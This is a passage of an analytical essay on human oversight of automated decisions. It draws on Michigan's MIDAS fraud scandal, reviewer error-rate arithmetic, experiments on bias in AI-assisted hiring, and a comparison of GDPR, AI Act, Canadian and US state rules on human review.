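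The district court's account supports this. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they used the same "logic trees", or decision rules, as MIDAS. A consulting firm had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. It told the agency to require a manager's approval for any decision that departed from the computer's recommendation, which would have made it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree.

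A further 15 percent of the reversals came from new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant. Correcting these decisions required asking the person, unlike the wage errors, which someone had to fix by changing the method for everybody.

### Accused without a hearing

MIDAS sent suspects a questionnaire and treated anyone who did not reply in time as having committed fraud. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and the form did not warn them of the consequences of not replying. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the amount overpaid.

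Mendyk's case helps separate the lack of a hearing from the errors, because the accusation against her was at least partly true. She had reported her wages wrongly, though she maintained it was an honest mistake. The agency sent its questionnaire and findings to her old address. It charged her about $32,700, more than two-thirds of it in penalties, and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. In 2017 she admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement with the agency. Even if the finding was correct, nobody had heard her explanation before the agency started taking her money.

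A federal appeals court was less critical of the agency in 2023, when it considered the claims of Mendyk and three others in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw). The court stressed that the agency had sent all four notices and that they could have appealed before they lost any money. It held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims, and it did not decide whether the notices were constitutionally adequate. Mendyk accepted that she should have kept her address up to date, but a right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know about the decision against them.

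Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, and he protested on time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund while his protest was still unresolved. Three months later it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money. Although the agency had corrected its error, the court treated the lack of notice and a hearing as a separate wrong, for which he and others could still seek damages if they proved their allegations.

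Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that people lost homes and vehicles as a result, and that many went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024. These losses support both the dignity and safety rationales, since a hearing at the start would have treated people better and would probably have exposed many of the errors.

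Some claimants did reach a person, but that person could not help them. According to a 2021 district court ruling, when people phoned the collections department with questions about a finding or an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers. Even the head of the department had no power to stop collection.

The same ruling quotes a September 2015 warning to the agency from the US Department of Labor. The department said that a finding of fraud required a complete investigation with an opportunity to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make such a finding. An agency could meet either requirement without the other, because an investigator could decide a case without speaking to the claimant, and software could wait for the claimant's answer before deciding.

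### When review reduces errors

The earlier examples of loan reviews and appeals follow from a general condition. Suppose that a machine gets a share *e* of its cases wrong, and that a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct results. The error rate after review is then:

(1 − c) × e + f × (1 − e)

Review therefore reduces errors only when c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

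A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct results would lower the error rate only if the machine is wrong in more than about 11 percent of cases. If the machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the reviewer removes 8 errors from every 100 cases and adds 4, so the error rate falls to 16 percent. If it is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the reviewer removes 4 errors and adds 4.5, so the error rate rises to 10.5 percent.

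The condition counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. In the second example, review would still be worthwhile if leaving a machine's error in place did more than 1.125 times as much harm as overturning a correct result. *c* and *f* may also change as the machine improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely sees one may stop looking, so *c* may fall just when it must be high for review to be worthwhile.

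In Michigan, the automated system was so inaccurate that a reviewer needed hardly any skill to improve on its decisions. If 85 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, deciding each case by coin toss would have cut the error rate to 50 percent. But investigators who relied on the flawed wage averages could correct almost none of the errors those averages caused. A reviewer needs something the system lacks, such as another method or a conversation with the claimant.

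*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that the result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer again corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions seen and overturns 5 percent of the correct ones. A reviewer who checks every case corrects 40 errors and adds 45, leaving 105. If the agency sends the reviewer only the 200 most doubtful cases, which contain 60 of the errors, the reviewer corrects 24 and adds 7, leaving 83. Reviewing fewer cases gives a better result here because errors are more common among the doubtful cases. But people whose cases looked routine get no human judgment, so an agency that owes one to everyone cannot use this method.

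### Recruiters and bankers who oversee AI

An early experiment gave reason to doubt that reviewers would meet the condition. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed online participants a risk-assessment tool's predictions and asked them to estimate how risky criminal defendants were. The participants were less accurate than the tool and could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the tool's. The tool also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Because the participants were not judges, later researchers studied professionals.

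The largest such study is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

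The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, one received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and one received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made little difference. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. The overseers therefore failed to stop some of the generic AI's discrimination, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

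Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. By the condition above, they overturned too many good recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, in which people follow a machine uncritically.

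The payments make the result harder to interpret, because the generic AI was more accurate. In the banking task, it was correct in about 92 percent of cases, compared with about 85 percent for the fair AI. Participants who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to accept advice they knew to be discriminatory. Real employees may feel a similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

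### Following biased advice

In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington found much greater reliance on AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants repeatedly chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI advice, then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports that they followed the biased advice about 90 percent of the time.

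Differences in the design of the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 percent. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing. When four candidates are equally good, following the AI is an easy way to break the tie, and no single choice looks unreasonable. The discrimination appears only in the pattern across many choices, so even a conscientious reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time would struggle to notice it.

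Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found, according to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two hurt performance when the AI alone was better than the human, and helped when the human alone was better than the AI.

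Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow from Vaccaro's comparison, which is with the better partner alone, not with how the pair performed before the model improved. In the worked example, when the machine's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, the error rate after review falls from 16 to 10.5 percent. People are better off with the improved machine, although they would now be better off still without the reviewer. On accuracy, this supports Huq's preference for better decisions over human ones.

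### Overrides and off switches

None of these experiments tested whether a human can stop a system that has broken down. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the human and the AI together outperform either one alone. The paper reports no new experiment, but its framework helps in interpreting the other studies. A finding that people rarely achieve synergy is a reason to be sceptical about case-by-case overrides, but it does not justify removing people's ability to shut the system down.

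In Michigan, many investigators failed to catch errors in individual files, but the agency's staff eventually noticed that MIDAS was finding fraud too often. They alerted the director, who had MIDAS's automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015. This oversight worked, but only after almost two years and tens of thousands of false accusations. Someone tracking the totals from the start might have acted much sooner.

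Overseers miss errors partly for organisational reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias depends on people's motivation and workplace as well as on the software, so the AI Act's requirement that providers make overseers aware of it addresses only part of the problem. They add that the bias is hard to prove in a real case, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with.

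Researchers know less about oversight in real workplaces than the number of experiments suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A participant who reads 12 pairs of profiles for a few euros has no backlog or manager and will never meet the applicants. Real reviewers may take more care because the stakes are higher, or less because they have hundreds of files to finish.

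### Fairness in a robot court

Most of the experimental evidence on dignity concerns what people regard as fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which members of the public rated legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. The experiments also varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. All else being equal, participants rated the human judge fairer.

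A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges, and in some circumstances participants thought the AI judge no less fair. Their preference for human judges was linked more to a belief that humans would decide accurately and consider the case thoroughly than to softer qualities that only humans have. Many participants may therefore have preferred a human judge because they expected a better decision. If so, their preference might weaken as they come to trust machines more.

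Preferences also depend on the kind of case. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants, who accepted that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster but trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated. The woman whose income fell while she cared for a sick parent might therefore trust an algorithm less with her loan application than someone disputing a parking fine would.

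In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who also found that AI made legal decisions seem less legitimate, studied decisions by companies. Notices and impact assessments did not generally make an algorithm's decision seem more legitimate. An appeal process helped when the outcome was bad, but most of that benefit disappeared if the company had based its decision on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race.

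### Can a hearing and an explanation replace the human?

The robot-court experiments suggest that people think a hearing and an explanation can make up for much of the lack of a human judge. But a human judge can provide both too, so finding out what the human adds requires comparing a human and a machine that both provide them. If people still preferred the human, the size of that preference would show how much they value a human for other reasons.

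The form of the dignitary argument also affects whether the substitute is good enough. Language models can read a claimant's statement and reply to it, so software might now satisfy the weak form. But a hearing before a machine, even a better one, would not satisfy the strong form or Tasioulas's demand that someone answer for the decision.

MIDAS shows that an apparent hearing can be worth little. Its questionnaire included an invitation to provide a statement and evidence. But the software could not determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency, so when it decided a case alone, a sincere account of an honest mistake made no difference. A claimant who filled in the box might have felt that she had given her side of the story, although nobody had read her statement.

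### Feeling respected and being respected

People can feel respected even when they have not been treated with respect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), a small laboratory study of a nutrition app, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some of their 30 participants real explanations of the app's advice and others explanations that conveyed no information. Both kinds produced similar levels of trust. An explanation of a meal plan matters far less than one of a fraud charge, but the result shows why a company could raise its satisfaction scores without giving people anything they could use to contest a decision.

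The outcome also influences how people judge the process. Martin and Waldman found that decisions with good outcomes seemed more legitimate, so an approved applicant may be content with a procedure that would have ignored any objection she made. Conversely, someone who committed fraud may resent an investigator who listened patiently and reached the right conclusion.

Some people have no complaint because they don't know what has happened. A Michigan claimant whose notice went to an old address would have reported no problem in a survey taken before she discovered the agency's finding. If the agency owed her a hearing, it wronged her when it decided without one, even though she only found out later.

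Surveys of perceived fairness can still show lawmakers which parts of a procedure matter to people, and help predict whether people will obey a decision or appeal it. But to learn whether an agency treated someone with respect, it is better to examine whether its notice arrived, whether it waited for the person's answer, and whether whoever read that answer could change the result. The Amsterdam judges asked Uber for this kind of evidence. Neither surveys nor case files can settle the strong form of the argument, because whether a machine's judgment wrongs a person even after a full hearing is a moral question.

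## How the designs differ and where the laws mix them

The two rationales lead to different designs because a review that gives people a hearing is not always the one that finds the most errors. The table below compares the laws on the six questions. It also includes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments.

| Law | Who can invoke it? | What triggers it? | When does the human act? | What must the human be able to do? | Can the person waive it? | Would it survive a more accurate machine? | Main rationale |
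|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person, though it binds regardless | Significant, solely automated decision | At the decision, or afterwards on request | Change that decision | Partly, by consent | Yes | Dignitary |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Authorities | High-risk classification | During use | Override and stop the system | No | Mostly | Safety |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Significant decision based on a high-risk system | Afterwards, if at all | Nothing | By not asking | Yes | Dignitary, weak form |
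| Platform directive, Articles 10(1)–(4) and 12 | Authorities and workers' representatives | Automated management of workers | Throughout use | Spot patterns and change the system | No | Yes | Safety |
| Platform directive, Articles 10(5) and 11 | Affected worker | Decision about that worker | At the decision, then on request | Decide, explain and reconsider | Only the explanation and review | Yes | Dignitary |
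| Britain, Articles 22A–22D | Affected person | Significant, solely automated decision | Usually afterwards, on request | Respond to a challenge | By not asking | Yes | Dignitary, weak form |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Affected person, but only the attorney general enforces it | Adverse outcome that software influenced | Afterwards, on request | Weigh evidence and change the decision | By not asking | Yes, though draft rules narrow it | Dignitary, weak form |
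| California privacy rules, from 2027 | Affected person, but the business picks the route | Significant decision without a human | Instead of the machine, or afterwards | Analyse the case and change the decision | By not asking | Not for some hiring and admissions tools | Dignitary, mostly weak form |
| California health-insurance law | Nobody needs to | Refusal, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Before the refusal | Judge the clinical issue | No | Yes | Safety |
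| Canada's directive | The government itself | High impact score | At the final decision | Make the final decision | No | Yes, unless the better system scores lower | Mixed |

### The pattern and the laws that break it

Most of these duties fit one of two patterns. A duty that serves dignity is usually enforced by the affected person, depends on how much the decision matters to her, and gives her a human who works on her case. A duty that serves safety is usually enforced by a regulator, covers a system for as long as it runs, and requires someone who can change the system or switch it off. People can usually decline the dignity protections but not the safety ones.

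Several laws do not fit this pattern. The human decision required by Article 10(5) serves dignity, but platform workers cannot waive it because the EU doubted that people who depend on an app for work can consent freely. California's health-insurance law requires human review before every refusal, as the strong dignitary form would, but it also requires the reviewer to have clinical qualifications, which suggests that its aim is accuracy. California's privacy rules create an individual right but exempt some hiring tools that work well. Colorado gives consumers a right that only the attorney general can enforce.

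In theory, the sixth question best distinguishes the two rationales, but the statutes barely differ on it, since only California's privacy rules make an explicit exception for tools that perform well. Legislatures that care about safety have good reason to require human oversight even when a machine is more accurate on average, because it can still break down or discriminate. A "yes" in that column is therefore weak evidence that a law is meant to protect dignity. Who can invoke the duty and whether the human must deal with one case or the whole system are better evidence.

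### A lender with 3,000 reviews to give

The difference between the designs matters most when reviewers are scarce. Suppose a lender's model refuses 12,000 applicants in a year, but the lender can afford only 3,000 careful reviews and has two plans for using them.

Under the first plan, reviewers look at the 3,000 refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those just below the cut-off. A quarter of these refusals are wrong, and reviewers correct 60 percent of the errors they see. Under the second plan, reviewers first hear all 2,400 people who ask, 12 percent of whom the model wrongly refused. They then use the remaining 600 reviews for likely errors.

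| Plan | Reviews | Share of refusals that are wrong | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely errors only | 3,000 | 25% | 450 |
| Requests first: people who ask | 2,400 | 12% | 173 |
| Requests first: likely errors | 600 | 25% | 90 |
| Requests first: total | 3,000 | | 263 |

Honouring every request therefore leaves about 187 more errors uncorrected. If the people who ask are typical of everyone the model refused, it made 1,440 wrong refusals, of which the first plan leaves 990 uncorrected and the second leaves 1,177.

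The example assumes that every review costs the same, that reviewers correct the same share of errors whoever the applicant is, and that they never overturn a correct refusal. If reviewers instead wrongly overturned 2 percent of correct refusals, the gap would grow only from 187 to about 193. Hearing from applicants might help reviewers find errors, as it did in Michigan, but this could not close the gap. Even if reviewers corrected every error among the people who asked, the second plan would correct only 378.

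This comparison depends most on the assumption that the lender can tell which refusals are doubtful. If it cannot, and 12 percent of the refusals are wrong wherever reviewers look, both plans correct 216 errors, so hearing the people who ask does not reduce accuracy. A lender that wants to turn down requests for the sake of accuracy should first have to show that its way of choosing cases finds more errors.

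The second plan is hard to defend on the safety rationale. It leaves 187 people without loans they should have had, so that reviewers can hear 2,112 people whom the model refused correctly. Requests might reveal a fault that the lender's own checks had missed, but the lender could find such a fault by reviewing only a sample of them.

On the weak dignitary view, the 187 errors are worth accepting because each of the 2,400 people had a claim to a hearing, however likely she was to win. If those who ask are spread evenly among the refusals, the first plan would review only 600 of their cases and leave the other 1,800 people without the hearing they asked for. Courts make a similar trade-off when they give a full trial to a defendant whose guilt looks obvious. The people still affected by errors also had the chance to ask, provided the lender told them about it. Otherwise, the errors in their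 cases go uncorrected for the sake of a right they didn't know they had.

A defender of hearings can still think that correcting errors sometimes matters more. If the model were used to refuse cancer treatment, 187 uncorrected errors could mean many deaths, and it would be strange to put hearings first.

Neither plan satisfies the strong dignitary form, because each leaves 9,000 people refused by a machine alone. Giving everyone a human decision with the same staff would mean much shorter reviews. If 3,000 careful reviews take 40 minutes each, the lender has 2,000 hours of reviewing time, or 10 minutes for each of 12,000 applicants. At that speed, some officers would probably sign without properly reviewing the case.

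The lender could also pay for more reviews. To hear all 2,400 people and still correct 450 errors, it would need 4,248 reviews, 1,248 more than it planned. The extra reviews would cost about €62,000 at €50 each. A legislature can get both hearings and accuracy by making organisations pay for both.

The law may settle the choice. A European lender that relies on the consent or contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR must honour every request for human review, regardless of the effect on its error rate. Article 14 of the AI Act favours the first plan, because it requires oversight that reduces risk. A lender subject to both must review the case of everyone who asks and find additional resources for the doubtful cases.

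### One duty with two justifications

The dignity and safety rationales can mix in three ways. A law can base one duty on both. One rationale can determine when a duty applies while the other determines what it requires. Organisations and regulators can also treat compliance with one law as compliance with another.

A single duty with two justifications doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Article 14, for example, aims to protect both safety and fundamental rights. Suppose an overseer at the lender has one hour left in the day and could either hear an applicant who has asked to speak to her or find out why refusals in one town have doubled. Both tasks protect fundamental rights in some sense, and the article doesn't specify which comes first.

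Laux and Ruschemeier find a less obvious mixture in the same article. Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias but does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine too little. Both cause errors, so a rule meant only to improve accuracy would presumably cover both. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have chosen to put human autonomy first, even if that meant accepting some human error.

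That choice could make decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to overrule them too often. Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 cases wrong, and an overseer corrects 40 percent of those errors but overturns 2 percent of the correct results. She removes 2 errors and adds 1.9. If a redesign makes her more suspicious, she might correct half the errors but overturn 5 percent of the correct results, removing 2.5 errors and adding 4.75. Applicants bear the extra errors, some of which may violate their rights.

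Without an answer, organisations can also choose the less demanding reading. Under Colorado's draft rules, a reviewer may sometimes check only that the software worked, even though the state's right to meaningful review sounds like a right to a hearing.

### Canada's impact score

In Canada's directive, the conditions that trigger human oversight come largely from the safety rationale, while the requirements themselves come largely from the strong dignitary form. Before a federal department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Decisions at level I often have brief and reversible effects, while those at level IV often have irreversible and perpetual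 ones.

At levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. A department's deputy head must also approve a level III system before it starts operating, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The directive's stated objective is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society, and to make decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. Its expected results also include procedural fairness and due process. Under its definition, the more significant a decision is for someone's rights and interests, the more procedural fairness is required. A trigger based on impact could therefore serve dignity too, much as Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how seriously a decision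 affects a person.

But the Canadian score depends on the system's design, algorithm and data as well as on what the person stands to lose. Suppose two departments use software to decide whether to stop paying similar benefits. One uses a simple rule and scores level II, while the other uses an opaque model and scores level III. Only the second department must have a human make the final decision, although claimants at both stand to lose the same amount of money. This difference makes sense if the human is there to control the software's risks, but not if each claimant is owed a human decision.

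A department could presumably also lower its score by reducing the risks. Its claimants might then no longer have a human decide their cases, because the software had become safer. An engineer would see this as a reasonable saving, but a claimant who believed she had a right to human judgment would not.

The duty fits the trigger poorly. If the aim is to reduce risk, having an official make every final decision may achieve less than checking the doubtful cases and watching for patterns. Michigan's investigators took part in thousands of decisions and repeated the computer's mistakes. The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes and train staff who work with higher-level systems, and these measures fit the trigger better.

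The human decision also does not guarantee a hearing. The official does not have to speak to the claimant, and the directive creates no new appeal, though it requires departments to tell people about any recourse they already have. A claimant could therefore get the human decision that the strong dignitary form requires without the chance to explain herself that the weak form requires.

The Canadian design is better than Article 22 in that it gives departments less reason to add a human who does nothing. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help, so adding a human doesn't release a department from its other duties.

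These requirements come from the 2023 version of the directive. GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for the results of a fourth review, which may have changed some details.

### Does AI Act oversight satisfy Article 22?

Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, many European lenders will have to comply with both the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, suggests that one set of measures could be enough for both, because meaningful oversight by a deployer under the AI Act "may also be sufficient" to stop a decision from counting as fully automated.

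The EDPB and the EDPS, two EU data-protection bodies, made a similar point about the draft Act in a 2021 joint opinion, more than two years before the SCHUFA ruling. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, they wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after SCHUFA, complying with the AI Act does not prevent a decision from counting as automated under Article 22. On their reading, a decision is automated if it rested decisively on the machine's result, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight. A bank could do both properly, train its loan officers and warn them about automation bias, and still find that they follow almost every score.

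The two views are compatible as worded, because Freshfields says only that AI Act oversight may be enough. But a cautious lender and an incautious one would respond to them differently, and Laux and Ruschemeier give the safer advice. A lender that complies with the AI Act has evidence that its officers could have judged each case, but Article 22 also requires evidence that they did so.

Oversight under the AI Act can satisfy Article 22 only if it works as a gate rather than a switch, so that the overseer considers the particular decision before it takes effect. Suppose one trained overseer watches the lender's 12,000 refusals on a screen and steps in 40 times. This might be effective oversight under Article 14, especially if she chose the right 40. But no human contributed to the other 11,960 refusals, so each was solely automated.

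Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to demand, since a human at a gate may approve everything. This is true if protection means fewer errors. But they compare an effective overseer with a perfunctory gatekeeper, and regulators and the Amsterdam appeal judges have refused to count perfunctory approval as human involvement under Article 22. Also, if someone has a claim to a human decision, an overseer who keeps the error rate low doesn't satisfy that claim.

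Complying with Article 22 does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act either. A lender whose loan officers carefully decide every application satisfies Article 22, but it may still breach the AI Act if none of them can stop the model or notice that it has begun to fail.

This mistake can be expensive, as Uber's fine showed, and can go undetected for years. A lender that believes its decisions are no longer solely automated will conclude that it doesn't have to tell applicants about the model's logic or let them contest the result. Levitina (2024) warns in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that without such information, people can hardly detect a breach or exercise their rights.

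Levitina fears "compliance washing", in which organisations satisfy the rules on paper without protecting anyone. She proposes always telling people about automated decision-making and how much humans contributed to it. This would help an applicant whether she wanted a hearing or suspected an error. The AI Act's duty to tell people about high-risk systems will partly achieve this, but it does not cover what the human did.

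Official guidance on how the two laws fit together is late. In November 2025 the head of the EDPS expected joint guidelines from the European Commission and the EDPB by early 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 a draft was still some months away (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). As of June, a final version looked possible by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

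The guidelines may not settle the matter even once they are published. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, reports that an EDPB official listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability among the guidelines' topics. Human oversight was not on that list, although Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, includes it among the main points where the two laws meet.

Enforcement may provide an answer sooner. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement. Data-protection authorities will therefore examine human review in hiring under Article 22 before most employers have to comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, so employers that wait for the AI Act before organising their reviewers may be too late.

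### One officer at the gate and the switch

Organisations can also mix the two designs by requiring one loan officer to approve each refusal before it takes effect and giving her the power to switch off the whole model. Baum and Laux see no contradiction in this, but they warn that an officer who must act for the process to work becomes part of what she is supposed to oversee.

This creates a conflict of interest. If the model has been wrong for months, the officer has been approving its mistakes all that time, and reporting the fault would reveal her own errors. She may also have targets for the number of files she closes, and she would miss them if she stopped the model.

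Long use of a system can also change how a person thinks. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. From working with its predictions, she has learned to see danger as the system does, even when she overrides it. They contrast her with a judge who receives a risk score but weighs it alongside her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means.

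The test matters for both safety and dignity. An overseer who has absorbed the model's idea of a risky borrower will miss the errors that follow from that idea. An applicant who is owed human judgment also gets less of it if the officer can no longer think about her apart from her score. Baum and Laux raise the point about oversight, but it applies equally to the claim to a human decision.

Baum and Laux propose two remedies for cases where nobody else can do the job. The first is to divide oversight into layers. A second person, independent of the officer, examines patterns in the decisions, and a third checks that the organisation follows the law. At the lender, the officer might approve 20 refusals from one town because each looks reasonable. An analyst at head office, who has never met the applicants and has no approvals of her own to defend, might notice that the town's refusal rate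 has doubled.

The second remedy is to design the system to show where the officer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. For example, she could record her view of an application before seeing the score, and the software could then point out any disagreement. This would be slower, but it would stop the score from shaping her first impression.

An independent benchmark is harder to find for refusals than for approvals. The lender learns whether the people it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of refused applicants, although some of them would default and end up in debt. Asking a second officer to judge the same file is safer, but the comparison is of little use if both officers learned the job from the same model.

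Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension. Layers protect safety better than dignity, because the analyst can make up for what the officer misses about the model but cannot give an applicant the attention that the officer failed to give her. A small organisation that can afford only one reviewer may therefore do better to have that person concentrate on individual cases and to pay an outsider to check the totals a few times a year.

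### When mixing does no harm

Mixing the rationales sometimes makes sense. A single conversation about the sick parent can serve both, whereas using separate staff for each would cost more and make the applicant explain her family's troubles twice.

How well one reviewer can serve both purposes depends on how often the people who ask have been wrongly refused. In the lender example, the error rate is 25 percent among the doubtful cases and 12 percent among the people who ask. Hearing everyone who asks therefore leaves 187 more errors uncorrected, which is 1,440 multiplied by the difference between the two rates. If 20 percent of those who asked had been wrongly refused, the number would fall to 72, and at 25 percent it would fall to zero.

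In Michigan the two purposes hardly conflicted, because so many of the computer's fraud findings were wrong that hearing the accused would have been an excellent way to find errors. The conflict is sharpest when a system is fairly accurate, the organisation can identify the doubtful cases, and it has few reviewers. Unfortunately, organisations often automate to reach that position.

The other argument for mixing is that it can help a law pass. One legislator may want human review because machines make mistakes, and another because people deserve to be heard. Both can vote for "meaningful human review" without agreeing on what it is for. If the alternative is no law at all, a vague right may be worth having, since courts and regulators can make it more precise later.

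Broad wording is much safer when a public body has to interpret it before organisations start to rely on it. Colorado's attorney general has to write rules and publish drafts, which businesses and consumer groups can object to. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers and deployers mostly decide for themselves what effective oversight means until the technical standards are ready. Because they also pay for that oversight, they have a reason to prefer the interpretation that needs fewer people.

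Legislators can also win support for both aims without merging them. The EU's platform directive appeals both to people who worry about discriminatory software and to people who think a machine should not fire a driver. It puts the duty to monitor software for patterns and the duty to have a human decide before closing an account in separate paragraphs, and a platform that does one well still has to do the other.
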